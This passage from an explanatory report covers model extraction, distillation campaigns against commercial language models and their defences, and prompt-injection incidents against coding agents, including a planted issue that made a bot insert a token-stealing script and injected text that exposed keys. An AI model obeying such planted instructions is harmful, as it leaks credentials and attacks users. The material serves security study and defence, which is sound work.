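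Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers, but this knowledge is becoming less necessary. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of every convolutional network they tested, with only a few extra queries. These networks examine an image through small sliding windows, and the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights shows the size of each window and how far it moves.

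Current language models are built on the transformer, a design that stacks many similar blocks. In the newest result, published on 3 December in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) reported recovering one complete block with just over a million parameters. The attack still worked when the block used the low-precision numbers common in commercial models, although the copy's error rose to as much as 0.8 per cent.

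| Target | What each answer contained | Approximate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | A probability | 41 on average |
| Logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | Yes or no | 2,050 on average |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves (Tramèr and colleagues) | A label and a confidence score | 1,150 |
| Network with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters (Jagielski and colleagues) | Raw 64-bit scores | 1.2 million |
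| Network with four hidden layers and about 13,500 parameters (Ito and colleagues) | One of ten labels | 5.3 billion |
| One transformer block with a million parameters (Zheng and colleagues) | 256 raw numbers | Under 500,000 |

The transformer block took far fewer queries than a much smaller image classifier because each answer contained 256 numbers instead of one label. Zheng and colleagues fed arbitrary lists of numbers into the block and read its output directly, which a language-model service would not allow. Its customers can send only tokens, which pass through dozens of blocks before an answer comes back.

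### One layer of a commercial language model

Customers could recover one layer of real commercial models in early 2024. At each step, a language model has an internal state, a list of h numbers. Its last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, W, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, with some versions of Llama, for example, having 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096.

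In a tiny model with five tokens and an h of 2, each answer is a list of five scores that mixes the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two lists that are not multiples of each other, every further list is a combination of those two. From this the attacker learns that h is 2 and which lists of scores the last layer can produce.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. They put the scores from n different prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. If H contains the corresponding internal states, then:

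```
Q = W · H
```

W has only h columns, so Q can have at most h independent columns, however many prompts the attacker sends. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition splits Q into independent components and ranks them by size. After the first h components, the sizes drop sharply to almost nothing, and counting the large ones gives h. The same procedure gives the attacker W · G, where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns. No query can remove G, because a model with the last layer W · G and correspondingly altered states gives the same scores:

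```
(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · state) = W · state
```

OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers gave four tokens a large bonus, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They then read the four scores relative to the reference and subtracted the bonus. Repeating this across the vocabulary produced a complete list of scores.

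| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the sizes. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the two larger models, and OpenAI asked them not to publish those models' sizes.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other changes, that customers be barred from using score bonuses and log probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack cost about ten times as much. Removing log probabilities would not stop the attack if the bonuses remained, because the attacker could adjust the bonuses until a different token ranked first. The most efficient version of this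 method needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

The recovered layer was of little use by itself because it can't produce text without the rest of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that a better technique would not remove this obstacle. In a toy model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one inner matrix without altering any output, so no number of queries could have recovered them. However, those weights had no effect because the toy model's inputs never used them, and a thief who only wants a working copy doesn't need such weights. The argument is therefore stronger against recovering the exact parameters than against building an equivalent copy.

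### The input that nobody tries

A program can also hide behaviour so well that no feasible number of queries is sure to find it. Suppose Pellworth's service accepts a 64-bit configuration code with each circuit. It ignores the code unless it equals one secret value, in which case it uses a different formula:

```
if code == SECRET:
    return special_estimate(circuit)
return normal_estimate(circuit)
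```

There are 2^64 possible codes, or about 18 billion billion. If ordinary answers contain no clue to the secret, the attacker can only try codes one by one. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 585,000 years, and a billion random guesses would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding the right one. Anyone who could read the source code would see the special case immediately.

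A copy without the special case would have almost perfect fidelity on random codes, since it would be wrong for only one in 2^64. But it would not be functionally equivalent, and if one of Pellworth's big customers used the secret code every day, the copy would be wrong for every circuit that customer submitted.

Neural networks can hide behaviour in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues proved that extracting some networks with two layers of 3k neurons takes on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit inputs and k = 8, such a network has 24 neurons per layer and takes about 2^64 queries to extract. They also showed that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights, so in the worst case a thief can't feasibly confirm that a copy is complete.

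These are worst cases, and the successful attacks worked because their targets had nothing hidden in this way. An algorithm trained or tuned to give good estimates for ordinary circuits is unlikely to have anything hidden this way either. But proprietary software often contains exceptions for particular customers or old products, and a copy is most likely to miss those exceptions.

### Language models that infer programs

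The attacks above assume that the attacker knows roughly what kind of algorithm is behind the service. When the attacker doesn't, a language model can help by proposing programs that would produce the observed answers. *CodeARC* (2025) tests this on 1,114 hidden Python functions. An agent starts with a few examples of inputs and outputs, calls the function with inputs it chooses, and writes a program meant to behave the same way. It can then submit the program to a checker, which looks for inputs where the program's output differs from the function's, and use any differences it finds to revise the program. The task was very difficult for the models of the time, but language models have since become so much better at programming that these results are weak evidence about current ones.

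*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses the same functions to test a method that chooses each query based on how much information it is guaranteed to provide. The method doesn't use the checker and submits one program at the end. This is closer to a real theft, because Pellworth would not tell a customer where a copy went wrong. A thief could still imitate the checker by sending the same circuits to the service and the copy, but would have to pay for each comparison.

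Both tests are probably easier than reconstructing a commercial algorithm. The functions are two to 74 lines long and come from public programming exercises, so a model may recognise an exercise from its behaviour even when the test hides the function's name. Pellworth's estimator would be longer, and no model could guess its constants from general knowledge, because Pellworth's engineers would have fitted them to measurements of real chips.

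The two approaches could work well together, however. An attacker might use a language model to guess that power depends on the number of registers multiplied by the clock speed, then solve equations to find the constant. The guess doesn't have to be right the first time, because the attacker can test it on circuits that weren't used to find the constant. The combination seems more dangerous to a company like Pellworth than either method alone, but testing it properly would require a private algorithm of realistic size.

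### Following a service as it changes

All the experiments above targeted a fixed system, but a commercial service changes whenever its owner corrects an error or retrains a model. Continuous extraction means querying a service over a long period to keep the copy up to date. It also lets the attacker space the queries far enough apart to look like ordinary use.

An attacker can detect a change without repeating the whole extraction if they send the same test circuits from time to time and compare the answers. If an update changes the estimates for 5 per cent of circuits, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The circuits whose estimates have changed then show the attacker where to send new queries, and may also reveal what the owner has been working on. Carlini and colleagues suggest that changes in a language model's last layer, or the lack of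 them, could similarly reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works.

Spreading the queries out makes each day's activity much less noticeable. An attacker who wants 100,000 answers could collect them in a year with 274 queries a day, or about 27 a day from each of ten accounts. A limit on each account would not stop this, and Carlini and colleagues point out that catching an attacker with many accounts means pooling all users' queries, which creates privacy risks. (The next section covers what owners can do about extraction in general.)

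Slow extraction is harder when the algorithm changes, though. If Pellworth updates its estimator every three months, only about 25,000 of those 100,000 answers will come from the current version. Equations that mix old and new answers may have no solution, and a model trained on both will learn a blend of the versions. The attacker has to record when each answer was received and repeat some of the queries. Continuous extraction therefore works best against a service that changes a little at a time, because most of the old answers stay correct.

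### What a customer could take from Pellworth

A customer who wanted to copy Pellworth's estimator would probably start with very small circuits. A circuit containing only a clock gives a baseline, and adding one component at a time shows how much power the service assigns to each. If the estimator simply added up the contributions of 300 kinds of component, 301 exact answers would reveal the whole formula.

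A good estimator is unlikely to be that simple, because the power a component uses depends on what it is connected to and how often its signals change. A separate correction for each pair of component types would add 44,850 unknowns. At a hypothetical price of $2 per estimate, the cost of recovering the formula would rise from about $600 to $90,000. Corrections for every group of three would add about 4.5 million more unknowns and bring the cost to about $9 million. The attacker would also have to guess the formula's form and build circuits that separate all these effects.

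These figures depend heavily on what the answers contain. If Pellworth's reports listed the power used by the clock, the memory and the logic separately, each query would give the attacker three equations instead of one. The attacker could also study each part on its own, which is much easier than working out all three from a total. Customers would find this breakdown very useful, so Pellworth would have a good commercial reason to provide it.

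A rival would probably settle for much less than the whole formula. One that makes only video chips could submit a few thousand video circuits and train a model on the estimates it receives. The copy might be poor on radio chips, but that wouldn't matter to this rival. It could also measure the power its own finished chips use and correct some of Pellworth's mistakes, which would make the copy's estimates more accurate even though they matched Pellworth's less closely.

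The rival would lack the reasoning behind the estimates. When Pellworth moves to a new manufacturing process, its engineers can work out which constants should change and refit them from a few measurements. The rival has only old answers, so it would have to measure many more chips itself or query Pellworth again.

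## How do rivals copy a model's abilities, and can its owner stop them?

Rivals copy a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. This is much easier than recovering the model's exact parameters, because the copy only has to be good at the same tasks. The owner can make unauthorized distillation slower and more expensive, and can often work out who is doing it, but no company that sells access to a leading model has shown that it can stop a determined rival.

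### From questions to a training set

A rival that wanted to copy a model's ability to fix bugs would go through four steps:

1. Choose the queries. The rival collects problems that exercise the skill, perhaps from public code, or asks the model to invent some.
2. Collect the answers. If possible, the rival also collects the chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers a hard question. It gives the copy examples of how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.
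3. Filter them. Bad answers would teach the copy bad habits. Code is easy to filter because a program can compile it and run tests on it.
4. Train the copy. The rival fine-tunes an existing model to predict the collected answers, one token at a time.

Rivals can also use a stronger model without taking any answers from it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes rivals who use one to remove errors from their training data or to grade their own model's attempts at problems. They then train their model to favour the approaches that earned high grades. A grade can be a single number, so this kind of copying may leave no trace of the stronger model's wording.

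Developers do all of this legitimately with their own models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explains that academics also distil commercial models, and that the industry mostly accepts this if they don't build a competing product.

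### An early experiment on code

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, tested whether a small model could copy one narrow skill from a much larger one. They targeted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which they said had 175 billion parameters. The better of their two copies started from CodeT5, an open model with 220 million parameters, about one eight-hundredth as many.

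The researchers sent questions from public datasets to OpenAI's model and trained CodeT5 on the replies. For comparison, they trained another CodeT5 on the datasets' own answers. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer.

| Task | Queries | OpenAI's model | Copy | CodeT5 trained on the public answers | CodeT5 before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
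| Write Python from a description | 2,000 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Translate Java into C# | 10,000 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 4.4 |
| Summarise code in a sentence | 8,000 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 3.8 |

On the first two tasks, the copy did more than twice as well as the model that had learned from the public answers. Both had trained on the same questions, so the improvement came from OpenAI's replies. On the Python task, a copy trained on the replies to only 5 per cent of the queries, or about 100, still scored 42 per cent higher than the comparison model. Training a copy took an average of just over five hours on a machine with four graphics processors.

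The copy's performance depended heavily on how the researchers wrote their queries. When each translation query included a few worked examples, the copy scored 72.2, compared with 36.3 without them. Asking the model to reason step by step helped slightly with writing Python but not with translation.

The copy's higher scores on two tasks are weak evidence that it is better than OpenAI's original model. The original lost marks for wordiness. For example, it summarized one function in a full sentence about checking access and updating data, while the reference summary was "Patch a resource". The code scores also compare text and structure without running the program, so a copy can gain marks by learning the style of the reference answers.

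Attackers can also use a copy to find inputs that fool the original. Li and colleagues looked inside their copy to see which parts of a program most affected its summary, then changed those parts without changing what the program did. In one case they replaced `x` with `x*x/x`, and OpenAI's model misdescribed the code. About 9.5 per cent of their altered programs fooled it every time, compared with at most 1.1 per cent for three earlier methods. An attacker with a copy of a company's malware scanner could alter malware in the same way to fool the scanner.

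The experiment shows that copying a narrow skill can be cheap, but both the target and the copies are now very old. More recent evidence about coding skills comes mainly from companies that say rivals have copied their models.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying from Claude through a total of more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

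| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Many of the prompts looked ordinary on their own. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The prompts looked suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. Some of DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

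MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic found it. Anthropic then happened to release a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it. A company that can switch models this fast probably has software that sends the same questions to any model and processes the replies automatically. The fast switch also means that an owner can't rely on new releases to stay ahead of copiers.

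Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers. The resellers spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers.

Google reported a smaller campaign at about the same time. According to CNAS and Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out its chain of thought. Google did not publicly identify the company responsible.

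Anthropic says with "high confidence" who ran the three campaigns it reported, citing internet addresses, request metadata, and other companies that saw the same activity. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the result, since the same article argues for limits on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. Even so, three American companies separately reported such campaigns, and Toner calls the evidence that Chinese firms are distilling American models strong. There is much less evidence about how much the models trained on these answers benefited from them.

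### What the US agencies added

In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* dates the advisory to September 8. The US agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

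The advisory is more specific about which models the companies used than Anthropic's article is. According to the advisory, Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model, and Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development and, according to the agencies, tried to convince the tool through prompt injection that it was a MiniMax product. Some of MiniMax's traffic may therefore have been ordinary programming work, although that too might break Anthropic's terms.

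Some details of the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had already come out that January. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to use. These slips don't show that the accusation is false, but they are a reason to want the evidence behind the lists.

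### The accused companies' replies

Much of the public argument has been about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, accused Moonshot of drawing on Fable and of building an internal platform for distilling American models. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang credited new methods, including a technique that he said made training on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training on 40 trillion.

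Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that his company deserved a Guinness world record for studying Fable, distilling it, and training and releasing K3 in 15 days, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He dated Fable's release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July, but Fable 5 had first come out in June, so Moonshot had somewhat longer. His argument still works against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, because nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in a month or so. It does little against the weaker claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be much shorter.

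*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims and praised K3's technical innovations. According to 李, OpenAI's Dean Ball, who attacked K3's release for other reasons, also accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

The Chinese government has both denied the accusation and defended distillation. In its July reply over K3, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. In September it called the accusations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global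 Times*. The charge of a double standard has some merit. American developers distil too, and authors, artists and media companies are suing them for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop notes in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. But distilling one's own model, or an open one, is different from using thousands of false accounts to access a competitor's.

### How much does copying explain?

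Copying has probably helped these companies, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is central to what they do. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that the firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not benefiting them. This is a good reason to think distillation has some value, but it doesn't show how much, because using a competitor's model may cost a company very little compared with developing the same data itself.

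Token counts are the closest thing to a measurement. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. It compares this with another estimate, that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked solutions in one stage of training R1. CNAS says that even a third of the Claude tokens would exceed this by orders of magnitude, but a third is 50 to 133 billion, only 8 to 21 times as many.

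DeepSeek's exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total, come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to between 120 and 325 billion tokens. On these figures, distilling Claude could have been very important to MiniMax and of modest value to DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek had other campaigns that Anthropic missed.

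Even MiniMax's total is small compared with the trillions of words used in a leading model's first stage of training, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much they help. Tokens from a stronger model can be far more useful than random web pages, especially in the later stages.

A proper test of how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. CNAS notes that nobody outside the companies has the model or the data, and that such runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, but that could mean that their makers copied the coding skills or that they worked hardest on the skills customers pay for. According to CNAS, the research organisation Epoch AI did find meaningful gains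 on particular tests in openly available distilled models, so the method can work.

Toner thinks distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, and that other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation is one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with a shortage of computing power. Another is to store a model's parameters as less precise numbers so that it runs on fewer chips. This view of distillation seems closer to the evidence than the agencies' version.

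### What the copy leaves behind

Distillation transfers a model's skills, but as Toner says, it cannot steal a model wholesale. After 13 million exchanges, MiniMax would have had a huge collection of examples of how Claude writes code and uses tools, but none of the software Anthropic used to train Claude. To steal the weights, a thief has to obtain a file that is probably several terabytes in size, while the ideas behind the training may be written in a few sentences of an internal document.

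A rival also can't get other customers' files this way. If a company had asked Claude to review its chip designs, they would have been in that company's own context window, and MiniMax's questions went into different ones. The exception is text that a model has memorised in training, which could appear among millions of answers. That would be training-data extraction, which is just as possible for someone who isn't trying to copy the model.

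A rival that copies a model also reveals something about its own plans to the model's owner. Anthropic could read MiniMax's questions, and it checked their timing against MiniMax's public product plans. A rival that sends Pellworth's assistant thousands of questions about one kind of circuit would likewise show Pellworth what it intends to build.

### When a smaller company should worry

A company with a specialised model faces the same threat if outsiders can question the model and it does something valuable that general models can't. Outsiders can't question NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, because it serves the company's own engineers. CNAS says rivals may target specialised developers such as World Labs and Chai Discovery, which may lack the defences of the largest companies.

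Pellworth's Verilog assistant meets the first condition, since licensees can use it. The second is less certain. Commercial models already write a good deal of working Verilog, and in the *VeriLeaky* experiment, training on private designs improved a model only slightly on average. If Pellworth's assistant is useful mainly because it can search the manuals, a copy of its answers would be a poor substitute for the manuals. A rival would benefit from copying only what the assistant learned from fifteen years of designs that a general model doesn't know. Pellworth could measure that by giving its assistant and a general model the same hundred problems.

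If the difference is large, copying would be hard to spot. Li and colleagues' largest set had 10,000 queries. Ten engineers at a licensee who each asked the assistant 20 questions a day would reach that number in 50 working days, without any false accounts. Those who copied Anthropic's models were noticed because they sent so many similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. A licensee that needs only 10,000 answers, and whose normal work involves asking about circuits, can look like an ordinary customer.

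A licensee could also easily filter the answers by simulating the assistant's Verilog and keeping only what works. Simulation is a much better test than Li and colleagues' check that the code was syntactically valid.

### Limiting queries and linking accounts

Capping each account's queries does very little against a network of accounts. These campaigns sent 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A developer's coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a day, so a lifetime cap low enough to limit the campaigns would have cut off ordinary developers first.

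Closing accounts has a similar weakness. CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, budgets for losing accounts by listing a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Stricter identity checks raise that cost, but Lawfare reports that intermediaries forge documents and have recruited people in poor countries to complete checks in person. Such checks are likely to be more of a nuisance for honest students and small firms without much paperwork than for a professional reseller.

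Linking accounts seems to work better. Anthropic has built tools that look for coordinated activity across many accounts, such as the payment methods and timing that DeepSeek's accounts shared. It also found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and traced it through request metadata and infrastructure. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with more use than one person could plausibly generate. But MiniMax still completed more than 13 million exchanges, and a check for sudden heavy use would also flag a start-up that runs a large job on its first day.

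False alarms add up quickly because most customers are honest. If a provider had ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones. About four out of five flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. Toner warns about this problem, which is a good reason to require several signals before closing an account.

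Copiers can also spread their requests so that no company sees the whole pattern. A customer can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to show model developers what its users send. Other services route each request to whichever provider is cheapest or best and pass it on under their own name. CNAS proposes that companies pool hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and companies can compare hashes without revealing the text. But changing one word of a text completely changes an ordinary hash, and the copiers who targeted Anthropic sent thousands of variations. The companies would need a kind of hash that gives similar texts similar codes, which would also make it easier to guess what an honest customer had written.

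### Showing customers less

An owner can also make each answer less informative. Rounding can help a service that returns numbers, such as Pellworth's power estimator, but a language model's owner has fewer options. The owner can withhold the probabilities behind each word with little effect on most customers, but that would not have stopped Li and colleagues, who never used them. Making the text itself less informative would worsen the product customers pay for.

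The chain of thought is easier to withhold, and many American developers now hide it. Copiers have responded by asking for it indirectly. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. A model's later explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still be good training material. Anthropic now tries to detect these indirect requests.

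Hiding the model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder for honest users to diagnose. An engineer who gets a wrong circuit from Pellworth's assistant can no longer see whether the assistant misread the specification or made an arithmetic error, and has to start again. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop a rival that uses the model only to grade the work of its own model.

### Spoiling the answers

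The US agencies recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without affecting legitimate customers. It gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has managed this.

A good training example and a good answer are nearly the same thing, so it is hard to spoil one without spoiling the other. If the alteration makes code wrong, a copier can often catch it by running tests. Li and colleagues threw away about 21 per cent of the translations they collected because the code was not grammatical, and their copy still did well. If an owner spoiled one answer in ten and the copier's tests caught every one, the copier would need only 11 per cent more queries. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already run quality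 checks meant to detect this kind of defence.

An error that passes the copier's tests would also go unnoticed by many customers. If most of the suspected accounts are honest, as in the example above, the owner would mainly be sabotaging its own customers. This would be reckless for a chip company, because a faulty circuit could go from Pellworth's assistant into a licensee's finished chips.

A milder version keeps the answer correct and changes only the explanation, perhaps by shortening it or leaving out steps. This doesn't damage the circuit, but it amounts to hiding the reasoning from selected customers without telling them. It should work best where the copier most needs the explanation, probably on hard problems, which is also where honest customers need it most.

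### Watermarks that show up in the copy

A watermark may help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. The owner makes the model use certain wordings more often, according to a secret rule. A copy trained on enough of the model's answers may pick up the same pattern, which the owner can then look for with a statistical test. Li and colleagues recommend that owners make more use of watermarks, though they did not test one.

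Suppose Pellworth's assistant often has a choice between two equally good ways to write a line of Verilog. A secret rule, which depends on the line before, decides which one it will usually pick. An unrelated model would agree with the rule about half the time. Pellworth asks a suspect model for code containing 400 such choices, and it agrees with the rule in 240. Chance alone would give about 200, with a standard deviation of 10:

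```
(240 − 200) / 10 = 4 standard deviations
```

If the choices are independent, a model with no connection to Pellworth would agree that often only about once in 30,000 tests.

The test needs far more evidence if the rival has mixed Pellworth's answers with a lot of other data. If the copy agreed with the rule only 51 per cent of the time, Pellworth would need about 40,000 choices to be equally sure, because a signal one-tenth as strong takes a hundred times as many observations. Pellworth can easily collect that many if the rival sells the model openly, but can't if the rival keeps it for its own engineers.

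A rival can also remove the watermark by having another model rewrite every answer before training. Rewriting ordinary text may lose some meaning, and rewriting code may introduce bugs. But with RTL, the rival can check each rewrite using the equivalence tools that chip designers use every day, and discard any version that behaves differently from the original. Watermarks may therefore be less reliable for chip designs than for prose, for which no such tool exists.

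The watermark does little harm to honest users, provided the two ways of writing a line are equally good. But it will also appear in code that licensees publish or pass on, and another company might train on that code without having used Pellworth's assistant. A positive test would show that Pellworth's answers had influenced the suspect model, but Pellworth would still need account records to show that the rival had taken them directly. It should keep those records for as long as its agreements with licensees allow.

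## Has any company lost code or chip designs this way?

As of early December 2026, no company has publicly confirmed losing proprietary code or chip designs because someone planted instructions for its AI system. The closest case is Cline, which makes a coding agent and probably lost a publishing key this way. Several companies lost large amounts of private code in 2025 and 2026, but the thieves mainly used stolen credentials and ordinary malware.

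CamoLeak, GitLost and EchoLeak were all demonstrations by researchers, and there is much less evidence of such attacks in real use. The companies accused of distilling Claude took valuable skills from the model, but they did not take anyone's files.

### Attempts in real repositories

Microsoft found planted instructions in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one case, the attacker opened an issue in a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot handled every new issue. The issue was disguised as a request for diagnostic telemetry but listed steps for the bot, ending with adding HTML to a page and proposing the change. The bot followed the steps. The HTML was an invisible image carrying a script. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the script would have run in readers' browsers and sent the attacker the tokens that kept those readers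 logged in.

The injection worked, but it was meant to attack the site's readers, and the code was already public. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to practise. Microsoft published examples without a count, so its observations show that attackers are trying this but not how often.

These attempts prompted the laboratory tests in which Microsoft got Claude Code's GitHub workflow to reveal a key. The planted text presented the task as a compliance review, and it mainly exposed the key to which Claude usage is billed. A thief could use that key to run up a bill but not to open a repository, although other keys on the same machine might also have been readable. An AI model that probed the workflow from outside for an hour found nothing, and the researchers found the flaw only after giving the model the software's code.

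An automated campaign in February 2026 included a more direct attack on a coding agent. According to StepSecurity, a program called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for 47 vulnerability patterns and recorded five successful sessions in two days in its own activity log. One target used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The program replaced that project's configuration file with hostile instructions, and Pillar Security reports that Claude Code detected and refused them within 82 seconds. The refusal is encouraging because configuration files were the most effective place for an injection in GitInject's tests, but it is only one case.

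In the same campaign, the attacker took over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and then published a malicious editor extension. The extension ran any coding agents a developer had installed, with the widest permissions available, and prompted them to collect access keys.

### What thieves have taken

The table separates the way in from the part played by instructions to an AI model.

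| Incident | How the attackers got in | Part played by instructions to a model | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Commands in a pull request's title, which a script ran | Malware asked victims' AI tools to find files | Thousands of credentials; about 7,200 private repositories made public |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably a planted instruction in an issue | Probably the first step | A publishing key |
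| Cisco, reported in April 2026 | Stolen credentials | None reported | Over 300 private repositories |
| GitHub, May 2026 | A malicious editor extension | None reported | About 3,800 internal repositories |
| Miasma worm, May and June 2026 | Stolen credentials and a malicious editor extension | One of five ways to start the malware | Credentials |

### Cline: a likely injection

In December 2025 Cline set up a GitHub job in which Claude read every new issue and could run commands on the host machine. The job had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). GitHub keeps files in this cache to speed up later jobs. Someone who took over the first job could put altered files in the cache, wait for the second job to load them, and then steal the second job's publishing keys.

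Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he says Claude ran his planted command every time he tried it on a copy of the repository. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within half an hour, but while replacing its keys it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active. On 17 February someone used that key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

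It is less certain that the thief got the key through prompt injection. Cline describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw, but doesn't identify a GitHub issue that exploited it. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind his own public tool leaves. He called the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but wasn't sure the intruder had used it. The commentary *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says more definitely that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it, and copied the method. That is the most likely explanation, because anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, and it gave direct access to the cache.

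Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data or altered its source code, which is public anyway. OpenClaw is also a legitimate program, so the headline about 4,000 compromised machines somewhat overstates what happened. But the next attacker might put malware in the package. If an engineer at a company like Pellworth installed it, the malware could read every design on that engineer's machine, even if Pellworth had never let an AI agent read a stranger's text.

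### Nx: AI tools as a search party

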